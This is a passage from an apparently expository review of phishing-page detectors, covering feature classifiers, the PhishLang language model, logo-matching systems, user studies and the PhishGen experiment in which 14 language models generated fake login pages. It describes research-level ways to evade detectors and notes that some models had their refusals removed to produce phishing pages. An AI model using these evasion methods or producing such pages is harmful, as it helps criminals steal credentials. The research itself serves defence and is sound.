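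The simplest way to combine features is logistic regression, which gives the probability that a page is phishing as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)),

where each *x* is a feature, each *w* is the weight that training has given it, and *b* is a constant. Take three features with invented weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5, and let *b* be −1. If all three features are +1, the sum is 2.5 and *p* is 0.92. If the feature with the largest weight changes to −1, the sum falls to −0.5 and *p* to 0.38, so a detector that flags pages above 0.5 would let the page through. The page might look exactly the same to a visitor.

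Google put a feature-scoring classifier in its Chrome browser. Researchers assumed that it used logistic regression, and in 2016 one team worked out enough about it to evade it. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) report in *SpacePhish* that this took more than 24 hours of constant queries, and that Google could have undone the work by retraining the classifier. They doubt that many phishers would go to such trouble for a page that may soon be on a blocklist.

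They therefore tested simple changes that a phisher could make without access to the detector. They built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three learning algorithms and three feature sets (the address, the HTML, or both). The changes reduced the detection rate of five of the six detectors that used both kinds of feature. The effect depended heavily on the algorithm. On one dataset, the detection rate fell from 86 to 36 per cent for logistic regression, and from nearly 95 to about 80 per cent for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the other dataset, the random forest was unaffected. Because a phisher who can't see the detector's score has to guess, some changes backfired, and raised one detector's detection rate from 56 to about 84 per cent.

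One remedy is to remove the features that a phisher is likely to alter. Changes to the HTML did not affect detectors that used only the address, and changes to the address did not affect those that used only the HTML. But removing features makes detection worse even when phishers alter nothing. On one dataset, the random forest that used only the HTML caught 5 per cent fewer phishing pages than the full detector, and its false positive rate was 2 percentage points higher. If one visit in 10,000 were to a phishing page, that would add about 200 false alarms for every phishing visit, which is a serious drawback when the change being guarded against had no significant effect on the full detector.

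Montaruli and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker who can see the detector's score after each attempt and keep the changes that lower it. With small changes to the HTML that left the page looking and working the same, they completely evaded the detectors from SpacePhish within 30 queries. The features these detectors use also go out of date without deliberate evasion. Purwanto and colleagues cite a study of phishing pages from 2020 in which only 8.9 per cent had the "bad forms" that earlier detectors had relied on.

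### A language model trained on the source

Some detectors now learn their own numerical representation of the HTML instead of relying on hand-designed features, according to *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of ways to detect malicious web addresses. PhishLang does this with a small language model that runs on the user's computer. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh trained it on 22,419 phishing pages and 26,000 legitimate ones from the Phishpedia collection.

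Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, in this case 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PhishLang therefore discards most of the page first. To decide what to keep, two researchers examined 500 phishing pages and noted which parts of the code contained something a visitor would read or use. They kept:

- titles, headings, paragraphs, lists and footers;
- links, buttons, forms and input fields;
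- scripts, embedded pages, clickable image maps and instructions that redirect the visitor.

The program drops styling and most of the layout, then writes out each remaining element with its type, text and selected attributes. It marks empty elements because phishing pages often contain links that lead nowhere.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then trained nine language models on these shortened pages. MobileBERT, which has about 25 million parameters, classified 96 per cent of the held-out pages correctly. It took a median of 0.39 seconds per page and used 74 megabytes of memory. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 97 per cent but needed about 34 seconds and a graphics processor. In the comparison on 5,000 pages, PhishLang's accuracy was 94 per cent and PhishIntention's 96 per cent. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained for the task, matched PhishLang on the shortened pages.

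The 96 per cent is probably too high. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, and kits are reused so much that copies of one kit could easily have ended up in both sets. PhishSim's test on later pages was stricter in this respect.

The live trial is better evidence. From 28 September 2023 to 11 January 2024, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran PhishLang on websites that had just received TLS certificates. It scanned 42.7 million domains and flagged 25,796 addresses as phishing. They checked 2,500 of these by hand, and 2,388 (95.5 per cent) were phishing pages. If the sample is typical, there were about 1,160 false alarms, or one for every 37,000 domains scanned. That is well below the one in 11,000 at which half of all warnings would be correct in the earlier example. But new domains are not representative of the sites people visit, and many contain little that could be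 mistaken for a login page. The false alarms were mostly broken or unfinished sites and pages that only advertise a domain.

The researchers used VirusTotal to look for phishing pages that PhishLang had missed, and confirmed 261. The real number is probably much higher, because VirusTotal failed to flag two-thirds of the phishing pages in Phishpedia's trial. Of the 261, 118 were in languages other than English, mainly Japanese and Spanish, and 82 were behind CAPTCHAs. Adding an offline translation program let PhishLang detect 115 of the 118. PhishLang still does not try to solve CAPTCHAs, since doing so can breach a website's terms of service.

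The trial also ended nearly three years ago, when language models were much worse at writing web pages than they are now. Most of the pages PhishLang found presumably came from phishing kits, so its 25,796 detections are weak evidence of how well it detects AI-generated pages. A model trained on forms, links and wording may handle new HTML better than a compressor does, and it could learn any patterns typical of AI-generated pages, but the trial tested neither possibility.

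### PhishLang in the browser

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also turned PhishLang into a browser extension, which checks each page on the user's computer and sends no data elsewhere. To test it, they built 500 harmless imitations of phishing pages for the 50 brands that criminals imitated most often. A fifth were ordinary fakes, and the rest used four kinds of disguise. The extension flagged 457 of them, or 91.4 per cent, on the first visit. Google Safe Browsing's enhanced mode caught 44.2 per cent, and Google's client-side check alone caught 15.4 per cent. Four commercial tools caught between 26 and 45.4 per cent. After seven days the commercial tools caught between 65 and 82 per cent, but few phishing campaigns last that long.

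The comparison favours PhishLang in some ways. The researchers designed the test pages using the same list of disguises they had used to sort the pages PhishLang had caught earlier. Nobody sent the links to victims, so the commercial services had none of the user reports and traffic that normally help them. Those services also set their tools to avoid false alarms, and this test measured only detection. Even so, the gap on the first visit is large, and about half of a typical campaign is over before security companies detect it.

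Speed may be the greater obstacle. The extension took a median of 0.59 seconds on a mid-range computer and 0.73 seconds on a cheap one, excluding page load time. Both exceed the few hundred milliseconds that Dalton and colleagues allow for a check in the browser.

### Altered pages and the fixes

Montaruli and colleagues used 16 kinds of change that don't affect how a page looks, two of them from SpacePhish. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh applied 15 of these to the 6,725 phishing pages in their test set, leaving out the one that affects a part of the page PhishLang ignores. Like Montaruli and colleagues, they assumed that the phisher can see the detector's score and keep the changes that work. They then fixed the weaknesses they found, either by changing the program that shortens the page or by retraining the model on altered pages.

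| Kind of change | Missed before the fixes | Fix | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that the browser doesn't display (8 kinds) | 4.1–15.0% | Leave out whatever the visitor can't see | 0% |
| Disguised addresses in links and forms (3 kinds) | 4.9–19.0% | Check where each address really leads | 0–1.7% |
| Disguised scripts | 20.9% | Decode scripts first, and retrain | 1.5% |
| Altered buttons and input fields (2 kinds) | 13.6–17.2% | Retrain | 1.1–1.2% |
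| Altered title | 11.3% | Extract the title without running scripts | 0.6% |

Before the fixes, 899 of the 6,725 altered pages got past PhishLang; afterwards, 91 did. Even the unfixed version did far better than the feature classifiers, which had failed completely against the same kinds of change. This may be partly because PhishLang discards much of what the changes affect, such as styling. Most of the fixes go further and remove anything a visitor would not see or use.

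Pages that use scripts to hide their behaviour were the hardest to catch. After the fixes, PhishLang still missed about one in seven of them because the training set contained few examples. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh collected 411 more in July 2024 and retrained the model on the originals and altered copies, which raised the detection rate for this group to 97.2 per cent. They also ran the improved detector on the stored pages from the live trial, and it flagged 1,778 more than the earlier version had.

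These results apply only to kinds of change the researchers already knew about. Retraining on one kind of change teaches the model to recognise that kind, and the researchers did not test the retrained detector on kinds it had not seen.

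## The view that similarity matching was failing before AI

Visual detectors were missing many phishing pages before language models could write convincing ones. If the causes were brands missing from the reference list, old logos and pages without a logo, then generated pages are not why similarity matching fails, and the detectors needed repair anyway. The main evidence for this view is a test by Ji and colleagues on phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, a period that began 17 months before the release of ChatGPT.

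### Seven detectors, one set of pages

Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million addresses from APWG's database of reported phishing. Many of the sites had already shut down, and the researchers' crawler reached 6.1 million. They grouped the screenshots into clusters of near-identical images, checked the clusters by hand and removed error pages. This left about 2.16 million pages in 4,190 clusters, imitating 270 brands. A fifth of the clusters held four-fifths of the screenshots, so the researchers took at most 1,000 pages from each cluster. The resulting test set had 451,514 pages, of which 312,355 imitated 110 brands on the detectors' reference list.

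The study tested the six visual detectors from PhishZoo to DynaPhish, plus Involution, a general model for recognising logos. All seven used the same brand information, so that none could do better just by having a longer list. The false-alarm test used 2,500 legitimate pages, which were monthly Internet Archive copies of 100 popular websites. DynaPhish is missing from this table because it has to query a search engine for each page, which made the full test too expensive.

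| Detector | What it compares | Detection rate, listed brands | Detection rate, all brands | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, then credential request | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logos against screenshots | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
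| Earth mover's distance | Screenshots | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo had a high detection rate, but it also flagged nearly every legitimate page, so the rate doesn't show that it could tell fake pages from legitimate ones. The two screenshot detectors missed most of the fakes for both listed and unlisted brands, and their detection rates were about the same for the two groups.

Phishpedia's 88 per cent on fakes of listed brands is almost the same as the 87.1 per cent Lin and colleagues reported when they introduced it, so it had not become worse on those brands. But Ji and colleagues' counts imply that it flagged only about 31 per cent of the fakes of the 160 brands missing from the list. To flag those, it must have mistaken some of their logos for a listed brand's, or found a listed brand's logo elsewhere on the page. Ji and colleagues attribute its false alarms on legitimate sites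 to the same kind of confusion.

Those false alarms are the more serious problem. If one visit in 10,000 goes to a phishing page, Phishpedia's rates would mean about 2,300 false alarms for each phishing page caught. PhishIntention raised none, but 2,500 pages are too few to show that it would be usable in a browser. A detector that wrongly flagged one page in 2,500 would make no errors in such a test more than a third of the time, yet would still raise seven or eight false alarms per catch. The 2,500 pages were also repeated copies of only 100 sites, so they are weaker evidence than 2,500 different sites would be.

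Even on listed brands, PhishIntention's detection rate fell from 90.6 per cent in its designers' test to 66.2 per cent in the test by Ji and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues tested it only on phishing pages that requested credentials, while Ji and colleagues did not filter theirs this way. In a smaller sample with one page from each cluster, 2,155 of the 4,190 pages did not request credentials. PhishIntention can follow links to find a login form, but only on a live site, and most of these sites had probably gone offline by the time of the test.

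DynaPhish, which extends its own reference list, did worst on that smaller sample. It caught 22 per cent of the phishing pages, against 57 per cent for Phishpedia and 49 per cent for PhishIntention with the same starting list. Ji and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to a filter that stops the search when certain words appear in the titles of the search results, which affected 44 per cent of the pages. DynaPhish also checks pages by submitting invented credentials, but this presumably contributed little because a stored page can't respond to a login. Because of the filter and the use of stored pages, the result is weak evidence about whether growing lists can work.

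### What 6,000 missed pages had in common

To find out why the detectors failed, Ji and colleagues manually examined 1,000 randomly chosen missed pages for each detector except DynaPhish. All of these pages imitated listed brands. For the logo detectors, they separated pages whose logo looked much like a stored one from pages whose logo was visibly different or absent.

Of Phishpedia's 1,000 misses, 736 involved a visible difference. The most common was an outdated logo, found on 194 pages. Another 157 pages had a different background behind the logo, and 88 had no logo. Outdated logos were also the most common visible difference among PhishIntention's misses, found on 154 pages, and another 44 pages had no logo.

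Ji and colleagues call these differences evasion strategies, but screenshots can't show what the criminals intended. A kit written in 2019, for example, will still contain the 2019 logo when a buyer puts it online in 2022. Some changes do look deliberate. In one fake Facebook page, the researchers found alterations in the parts of the logo that mattered most to the detector, where a person would hardly notice them. They treat this single example only as a possible sign of calculated evasion.

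The other 264 pages that Phishpedia missed had a logo that looked right to the researchers. In 19 cases the detector had picked out the wrong part of the page, and in 39 the page failed one of the other checks. In the remaining 206, Phishpedia found the right logo but gave it too low a score. Nearly all of these scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues describe the scores as just below the threshold, but 0.6 is well below it. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees from the nearest stored logo, and the threshold corresponds to 34 degrees. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch these pages but would also flag a great many legitimate ones.

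PhishIntention's misses had different causes. In 377 of the 1,000, the logo looked right and the detector had found it, but only 28 of these pages were missed because of a low similarity score. The other 349 were missed because they failed another check, either for a credential request or for the logo's proportions. If the sample is typical, those 349 represent about 12 of the 34 percentage points by which PhishIntention falls short of a perfect score on listed brands. Similarity matching had worked on them, but the step that Liu and colleagues added to reduce false alarms then let them through.

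It's hard to tell which part of a page caused a screenshot detector to miss it, so Ji and colleagues looked only at the scores. With the earth mover's distance, 93.4 per cent of the misses scored between 0.90 and the threshold of 0.94. Lin and colleagues had found that harmless pages can score just as high, so these scores don't mean that the detector nearly succeeded.

### Simple changes and calculated ones

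Much academic work on fooling detectors concerns optimised perturbations, such as the faint noise that Lin and colleagues added to logos. Many algorithms calculate these perturbations using the model's gradient, a set of numbers that shows how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly.

Ji and colleagues compared optimised perturbations with changes that anyone could make in an image editor. They altered the logos on screenshots of 110 brands' genuine pages and paired the screenshots with 1,321 imitation domains, which differ slightly from the real addresses, for example by a typing error. Phishpedia flagged 68 per cent of the combinations when the logo was unaltered, about 59 per cent with optimised perturbations and 11 per cent with the logo removed. For PhishIntention, the figures were 24 per cent, 21 per cent and under 1 per cent.

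Among the visible changes, removing the logo or changing its colours or lettering caused most of the damage to Phishpedia, while rotating or rescaling the logo had almost no effect. Phishpedia's average over all the visible changes was 53 per cent, not far below its result for perturbations. This comparison understates what perturbations can do, because Ji and colleagues calculated them against one model and then tested them on others. The noise that Lin and colleagues aimed at Phishpedia's own network did far more damage until they added a defence.

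Phishpedia missed about a third of the imitation domains even when the pages were perfect copies. One weakness Ji and colleagues identify is that the detectors compare only part of the domain name, so an imitation address can pass as the brand's own. Checking the complete registered domain would close this gap, which does not depend on how the page looks or who wrote it.

Criminals seem to prefer simple changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradients and found none. They also asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which analysts had to judge instead. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the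 researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few attempts as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 attempts, relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. The researchers attribute this to cost, since a criminal who can succeed with an old trick has no reason to pay for a sophisticated one.

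*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* says of the claim in its title, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Its data could not have settled the question, because the 9,000 pages were those the detector had given middling scores. A successful gradient-based attack would lower a page's score until the detector confidently passed it, and no analyst would see the page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still cites the finding as grounds for thinking that real intruders don't use gradients.

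Meanwhile, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) had used generative AI to change the logo itself in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*. They relied on the idea that people overlook large changes to a logo if its general character stays the same. They used alternative lettering for text logos and a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, for pictorial ones. Logos designed to fool PhishIntention also fooled Phishpedia at least 80 per cent of the time for 17 of 18 brands. This shows that a generator can exploit the weakness of logo matching, but not that generators created it, and Hao and colleagues had to aim their generator at a detector whose design they knew.

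An attacker can delay the logo, as in the 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, without using gradients or a generator. The study's browser extension looks for logos that appear between one screenshot and the next, and it warned on 23 of the 24 test pages.

### Whether altered pages still fool people

A page that gets past a detector is useless to a criminal if visitors recognise it as fake. Ji and colleagues checked 500 of their altered logos themselves but did not test them on users. Four other studies tested altered pages on people, and the pages generally remained convincing, though often slightly less so than ordinary phishing pages.

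The largest study is *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024). They told 470 people that the study was about phishing and showed each of them 15 screenshots, about half of them genuine. One group recognised 51 per cent of the ordinary phishing pages it saw, and the other recognised 62 per cent of the altered ones.

The average covers large differences between types of altered page. The researchers had made some of the pages themselves, to evade a detector that reads the page's code. Participants recognised 85 per cent of those with added spelling mistakes, but only 50 to 56 per cent of those with extra images, a visible password or a new background, no better than for ordinary phishing pages. The rest were real phishing pages that had got past the visual detector in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, and participants recognised 63 per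 cent of those.

Hao and colleagues found much the same with their altered logos. Their 150 participants recognised 59 per cent of the altered pages and 45 per cent of the ordinary ones.

In the 2024 study by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, ordinary phishing pages fooled people 49 per cent of the time and altered pages 38 per cent, so altering a page lost the attacker about a fifth of the potential victims. A loss of this size would rarely deter a criminal. If the altered page always gets past the detector, it fools more people overall whenever the detector would have stopped more than about a fifth of the ordinary pages. Every detector in Ji and colleagues' test stopped more than that on listed brands. The calculation assumes that people behave in a browser as they did in the study, which is doubtful because a warning about phishing makes people more suspicious than usual.

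Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) avoided that warning in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* They showed 126 people 20 screenshots, of which 18 were real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's visual detector. They asked how strongly people agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand. The average answer was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the first five fakes averaged about 4.5. People who knew the brand were slightly easier to fool than those who didn't.

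The wording probably raised these scores, since somebody could agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page without considering whether Netflix made it. The researchers also chose the 18 pages to cover a range of quality. Most of the hundreds that the company supplied were crude, and the researchers thought that most people would suspect something, so a page that escapes detection does not always fool people.

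Participants in the 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues trusted about 70 per cent of the pages with delayed elements, even though the researchers had warned them that phishing sites might tamper with loading. The figure ranged from 57 per cent for the strongest combination of effects over five seconds to 83 per cent for a blurred logo that sharpened within two seconds. The researchers did not compare these pages with phishing pages that loaded normally, so the results don't show how much the delay reduced trust.

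None of these studies tested pages without a logo, although removing the logo was the change that hurt Phishpedia most in Ji and colleagues' test. Lin and colleagues had argued that such pages would confuse visitors, but people may depend on the logo less than detectors do. When participants in the 2024 study by Yuan, Hao and colleagues explained why they thought a page was phishing, 38 per cent of the answers mentioned its text, 23 per cent its layout and only 9 per cent images.

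### Refreshing the list and retraining the model

Defenders can respond to most of these failures without giving up on similarity matching. They can expand the reference list and train models on altered logos that the models failed to recognize. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026), a small project, argues for keeping the approach because a brand's appearance rarely changes, however often criminals rewrite their code. It acknowledges that a visual model has very little evidence to use when a form has no logo.

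Ji and colleagues raised Phishpedia's detection rate on listed brands from 74.5 to 88.0 per cent, or about 42,000 more phishing pages, by adding 103 logos to their original list of 3,064 logos for 277 brands. The added logos came from archived pages from 2016 to 2023, and most differed only slightly from earlier versions. They recommend keeping old logos as well as adding new ones.

PhishIntention improved only from 65.6 to 66.2 per cent, presumably because the part of its network that reads letters could already handle small changes and because many of its misses had nothing to do with the logo. The better list therefore helped most with the detector that raises too many false alarms to use in a browser, and did little for PhishIntention, which raised none. Ji and colleagues give only one false positive rate for each detector, so the effect of the extra logos on false alarms is unknown.

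Part of the improvement also depended on hindsight, since a detector running in 2021 couldn't have had a logo from 2023. In practice, that part would come later, and the delay matters because campaigns are so short. A logo list updated within a week would protect people from the next campaign with the same logo, but not from the one that revealed the logo was missing.

The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe has two thresholds. Pages that score between them go to analysts, and the company keeps its system up to date by using these difficult cases to build better detectors. About 9,000 phishing pages in a month is almost 300 a day, which is a lot of work even for a large company. Pages can also reach users before analysts review them, and those with low scores never reach an analyst.

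Retraining helps against altered logos as well. Hao and colleagues tested retraining on such logos, among other defences, against their own attack, and Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider it a workable remedy for attacks on the logo comparison. Ji and colleagues also recommend it, along with reading the text in logos, cleaning up images before comparing them and combining the logo with other evidence from the page. None of this helps when the logo is absent or has not loaded.

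Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested PhishIntention as its designers had released it, without updating its list of brands. They collected 2,000 live phishing addresses over ten days in May 2025, which left 991 pages after they removed errors and duplicates. PhishIntention flagged 125 of these, or 12.6 per cent. The pages imitated 162 brands, of which only 48 were on the list. Removing duplicates probably made the result worse than it would be in everyday use, because it gave rarely imitated brands more weight. Some of the pages may also have been generated by AI. But with more than two-thirds of the brands missing, the age and length of the list are enough to explain most of the failure.

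### Old weaknesses and new pages

Ji and colleagues did not record who or what wrote each page, so their test can't directly measure the effect of AI generation. But it shows that detectors were failing against methods that don't require a language model. A criminal using a phishing kit from 2015 can get past a logo detector by imitating a bank that isn't on the detector's list, using an old logo or leaving the logo out.

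Language models could still make these weaknesses matter more. If a small credit union became as easy to imitate as PayPal, more phishing pages might imitate unlisted brands. In Ji and colleagues' set, 69 per cent of the pages imitated listed brands. If that share fell to 50 per cent and Phishpedia's detection rates for listed and unlisted brands stayed the same, its overall rate would fall from 70 to about 60 per cent.

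The argument about cost is open to a similar objection. Apruzzese and colleagues reasoned that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, which in 2022 meant old tricks. If a model can redraw a logo or rebuild a page for almost nothing, more elaborate methods may become the cheap ones. Their reasoning would still hold, but it would no longer imply that criminals keep to simple changes.

Ji and colleagues also tested only detectors that compare pages with real brands, and none that compare a page with earlier fakes. Their collection suggests that a detector of the second kind would have had many similar pages to match against, since each cluster held more than 500 pages on average. But they had kept only clusters with more than 20 screenshots, which covered over 90 per cent of the pages they collected. A page written for a single campaign or visitor would most likely have been among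 the rare designs they dropped.

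## The dispute over generated pages: do they escape or repeat themselves

Collections of reported phishing pages rarely record what wrote each page, so researchers have had to generate their own pages to test detectors. The largest such experiment, *PhishGen*, produced the main evidence for two different conclusions. One is that generated pages escape detection, since they often have neither a recognisable logo nor copied code. The other is that pages from the same model resemble one another, so a defender who has seen a few may recognise the rest.

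### An early comparison

Three years ago, security tools seemed to treat generated pages much like other fakes. Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard write 80 phishing pages each. Three coders scored every page from 1 to 5 on how closely it resembled the target. About half of GPT-4's pages averaged above 4, while four-fifths of Bard's scored about 2.8 or less.

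The researchers then put 160 of the best pages online, in a harmless form that collected no data, alongside 160 fakes made by people. Of the human-made fakes, 140 copied the designs of reported phishing pages, and the coders built the other 20. The researchers reported all 320 pages to blocklists and checked every hour, for up to seven days, how many of the 80 tools on VirusTotal flagged each one. The average scores for the two groups did not differ significantly.

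The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. The test is also weak evidence about similarity matching, because many of the tools on VirusTotal rely on blocklists to which the researchers had reported the pages, so a tool could flag a page without examining its logo or code.

### What PhishGen measured

In *PhishGen*, Ji and colleagues had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the American bank Wells Fargo. Four were commercial models available online, six were smaller models that anyone can download, and four were downloadable models that other developers had altered to remove their refusals. The newest was GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The models worked from a written description, a screenshot of the genuine page, its HTML or a combination of these. They produced 28,121 pages that displayed properly.

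The researchers didn't edit the code by hand, because they wanted to know what someone with little programming skill could produce. But they regenerated 9,383 faulty pages with tighter instructions, which may have made the final set more uniform than a criminal's first attempts.

For comparison, they went through 4,409 phishing kits from an APWG database and found 64 that imitated the same four brands. Facebook had 26 of these, Wells Fargo 19, Amazon 13 and PayPal 6. They then measured several things:

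- whether the brand's name appeared in the page's text;
- whether Google's image-recognition service found the brand's logo;
- whether Phishpedia, the detector that compares logos, matched the page to the brand;
- the homogeneity of the pages, meaning the share that fell into the largest cluster of near-identical screenshots;
- whether the page captured and stored an invented login.

They also asked people to rate how closely the generated pages resembled the real ones.

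Many of the generated pages were useless to a criminal. Only 38.7 per cent captured and stored the login, compared with 57.8 per cent of the kits, and the researchers could not check another 20 per cent of the kits. The most common fault was a form that seemed to work but saved nothing. Generating a page took between six seconds and six minutes, depending on the model. That is fast enough to prepare a new page for every campaign, but usually too slow to generate one while a visitor waits.

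### The evidence that generated pages escape

Phishpedia flagged 15.5 per cent of the generated pages and 53.1 per cent of the kits' pages. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to how each source shows the brand. A kit usually includes a copy of the real logo file, so its logo closely matches the one Phishpedia has stored. A model has to redraw the logo in code, but often it just writes the brand's name as text, which Phishpedia ignores. The name appeared on 84.4 per cent of generated pages and 90.6 per cent of kit pages, but Google's service found the logo on only 18.2 per cent of generated pages and 42.2 per cent of kit pages.

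The small number of kits can't explain a gap this large. If the 64 kits were a random sample, Phishpedia's true detection rate on kits would probably be between 41 and 65 per cent. Its rate on live phishing pages may be higher, since it caught 88 per cent of those imitating listed brands in the 2025 test of seven detectors. But six PayPal kits are far too few to draw conclusions about that brand.

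Ji and colleagues write that Phishpedia caught Facebook and Amazon imitations most often, at about 87.5 and 86.5 per cent, but those figures are for one model, GPT-4.1. The combined counts for all 14 models give rates of about 33 per cent for Facebook, 16 per cent for Amazon and 11 per cent each for PayPal and Wells Fargo.

The logo figures for Wells Fargo are also doubtful. Google's service found no Wells Fargo logo on any page, generated or from a kit, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the bank without its logo. Yet Phishpedia, which needs a logo to match a page, flagged 9 of the 19 Wells Fargo kits and 620 of the generated pages. Google's service probably can't recognise the Wells Fargo logo, perhaps because it is mostly lettering. Without Wells Fargo, the share of pages with a logo rises to about 24 per cent for generated pages and 60 per cent for kits. The gap remains,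 but the models drew more logos than the headline figure suggests.

A generated page can carry a recognisable logo and still escape detection. Google's service recognised PayPal's logo on 1,421 generated pages, but Phishpedia flagged only 648. The models presumably drew the logo well enough for Google's general recognition service but not well enough to reach Phishpedia's threshold.

An average over 14 models is a poor guide to the pages criminals would choose. The table combines results across the four brands for six of the models.

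| Source of the pages | Likeness rating (1 to 5) | In the largest cluster | Logo found | Flagged by Phishpedia | Captured a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 89.6% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.94 | 91.9% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.67 | 86.7% | 24.0% | 29.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.36 | 82.6% | 31.5% | 19.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.20 | 85.6% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 33.6% |
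| Phi-3.5 Vision | 1.29 | 50.1% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| All 14 models | 2.02 | 73.0% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| 64 kits | not rated | 20.3% | 42.2% | 53.1% | 57.8% |

GPT-4.1 made the most convincing pages and the most that worked, and Phishpedia flagged a larger share of them than of the kits. The three models whose pages captured logins most often (GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini) wrote about a fifth of all the pages but accounted for 62 per cent of the detections. Most of the pages that escaped detection came from models that made poor imitations. Defenders most need to know how many pages both worked and escaped detection, but Ji and colleagues don't give that number.

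Llama 4's results are worrying because nearly four in five of its pages captured a login and Phishpedia flagged only one in five. Its pages imitating Amazon and Facebook got ratings of 2.8 and 2.9, close to GPT-4.1's average. The evidence that generated pages escape detection is therefore weaker than the 15.5 per cent figure makes it look, but a criminal with the right model could still get many usable pages past a logo detector.

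### The evidence that generated pages repeat themselves

The same pages look much less elusive when compared with one another. Ji and colleagues grouped near-identical screenshots for each model and brand, and the largest groups together held 73.0 per cent of the generated pages, compared with 20.3 per cent for the phishing kits. Of the 498 Amazon pages that GPT-4.1 wrote, 487 were in a single group.

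The generated pages also had similar code. Depending on the model, they averaged between 17 and 49 HTML tags, nested five to eight levels deep, while kit pages averaged 150 tags and 16 levels. Kit pages were much longer, averaging 28,551 tokens compared with 199 to 811 for generated pages. One very large kit accounts for more than half of the kit average, but the other 63 still average about 13,700 tokens.

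The generated pages also showed patterns in their CSS, the code that sets a page's colours, spacing and lettering. Their login forms usually specified padding, and many had shadows and rounded corners, but they seldom set the typeface or line height, whereas every form on the four companies' genuine login pages set both. Ji and colleagues suggest that companies choose their lettering once for a whole website, while a model writes each page separately. Kits had a third style, with settings for old browsers inherited from the pages they copied. The researchers propose that detectors look for the imbalance between layout and typography, in addition to the existing checks for logos and kits.

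Nobody has shown that such a detector would work. Ji and colleagues measured how alike the pages were, but they didn't test whether a detector given some of the pages could find the others, or how many ordinary login pages would match the same patterns. GPT-5.1's pages clustered tightly, but most were generic login forms, which many legitimate websites also have. The typography signal is no better established, since it rests on four genuine pages from large companies that can afford design departments.

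Accurate copying causes some of the repetition. If a model copied Facebook's login page perfectly every time, all its copies would be in one cluster, and a detector that compares pages with real brands would flag them all. Average ratings were 3 or below, so most of these clusters probably come from the models' own tendencies, but the homogeneity figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

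The comparison with kits also overstates how repetitive models are relative to what defenders normally see. Ji and colleagues counted each kit once, but criminals put the same kit on many sites. In a study of 4,153 kits that the paper cites, an identical landing-page script appeared on about 47 domains on average. Small samples distort the figure as well. No two of the six PayPal kits looked alike, yet the largest cluster is still recorded as one kit out of six, or 16.7 per cent. A fair comparison would be between all the live pages from one kit and all the live pages from one model, and the kit's pages would probably be more repetitive.

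### Sameness in newer models and on honest sites

The newest model in *PhishGen* is now a year old, but later models still repeat themselves when they design ordinary pages. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models 80 pairs of briefs, each pair for the same kind of screen but different types of product. On a scale where 0 means the same design, a model's two designs differed by 0.581 on average, compared with 0.902 for human designers. The models can produce more variety, since their designs for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811.

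GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other companies' models, but they changed least between the two briefs. Both traits would help a detector recognise a particular model's work. This doesn't settle the question for phishing, because the briefs left the models free to design as they liked, whereas a page that imitates PayPal has to look like PayPal. When the target fixes the appearance, the model's habits can show mainly in the code, which this benchmark didn't compare.

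Legitimate AI-generated websites also tend to look alike. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied 73 promotional sites that graduate students had built with the AI website builder Lovable. Each student chose a different real business, and the marking scheme rewarded original design. Even so, 64 of the sites (88 per cent) fell into six visual groups. The number of groups varied from three to twelve depending on the settings of the analysis. The study had no comparable set of handmade sites, so it can't show how much of the sameness came from the AI.

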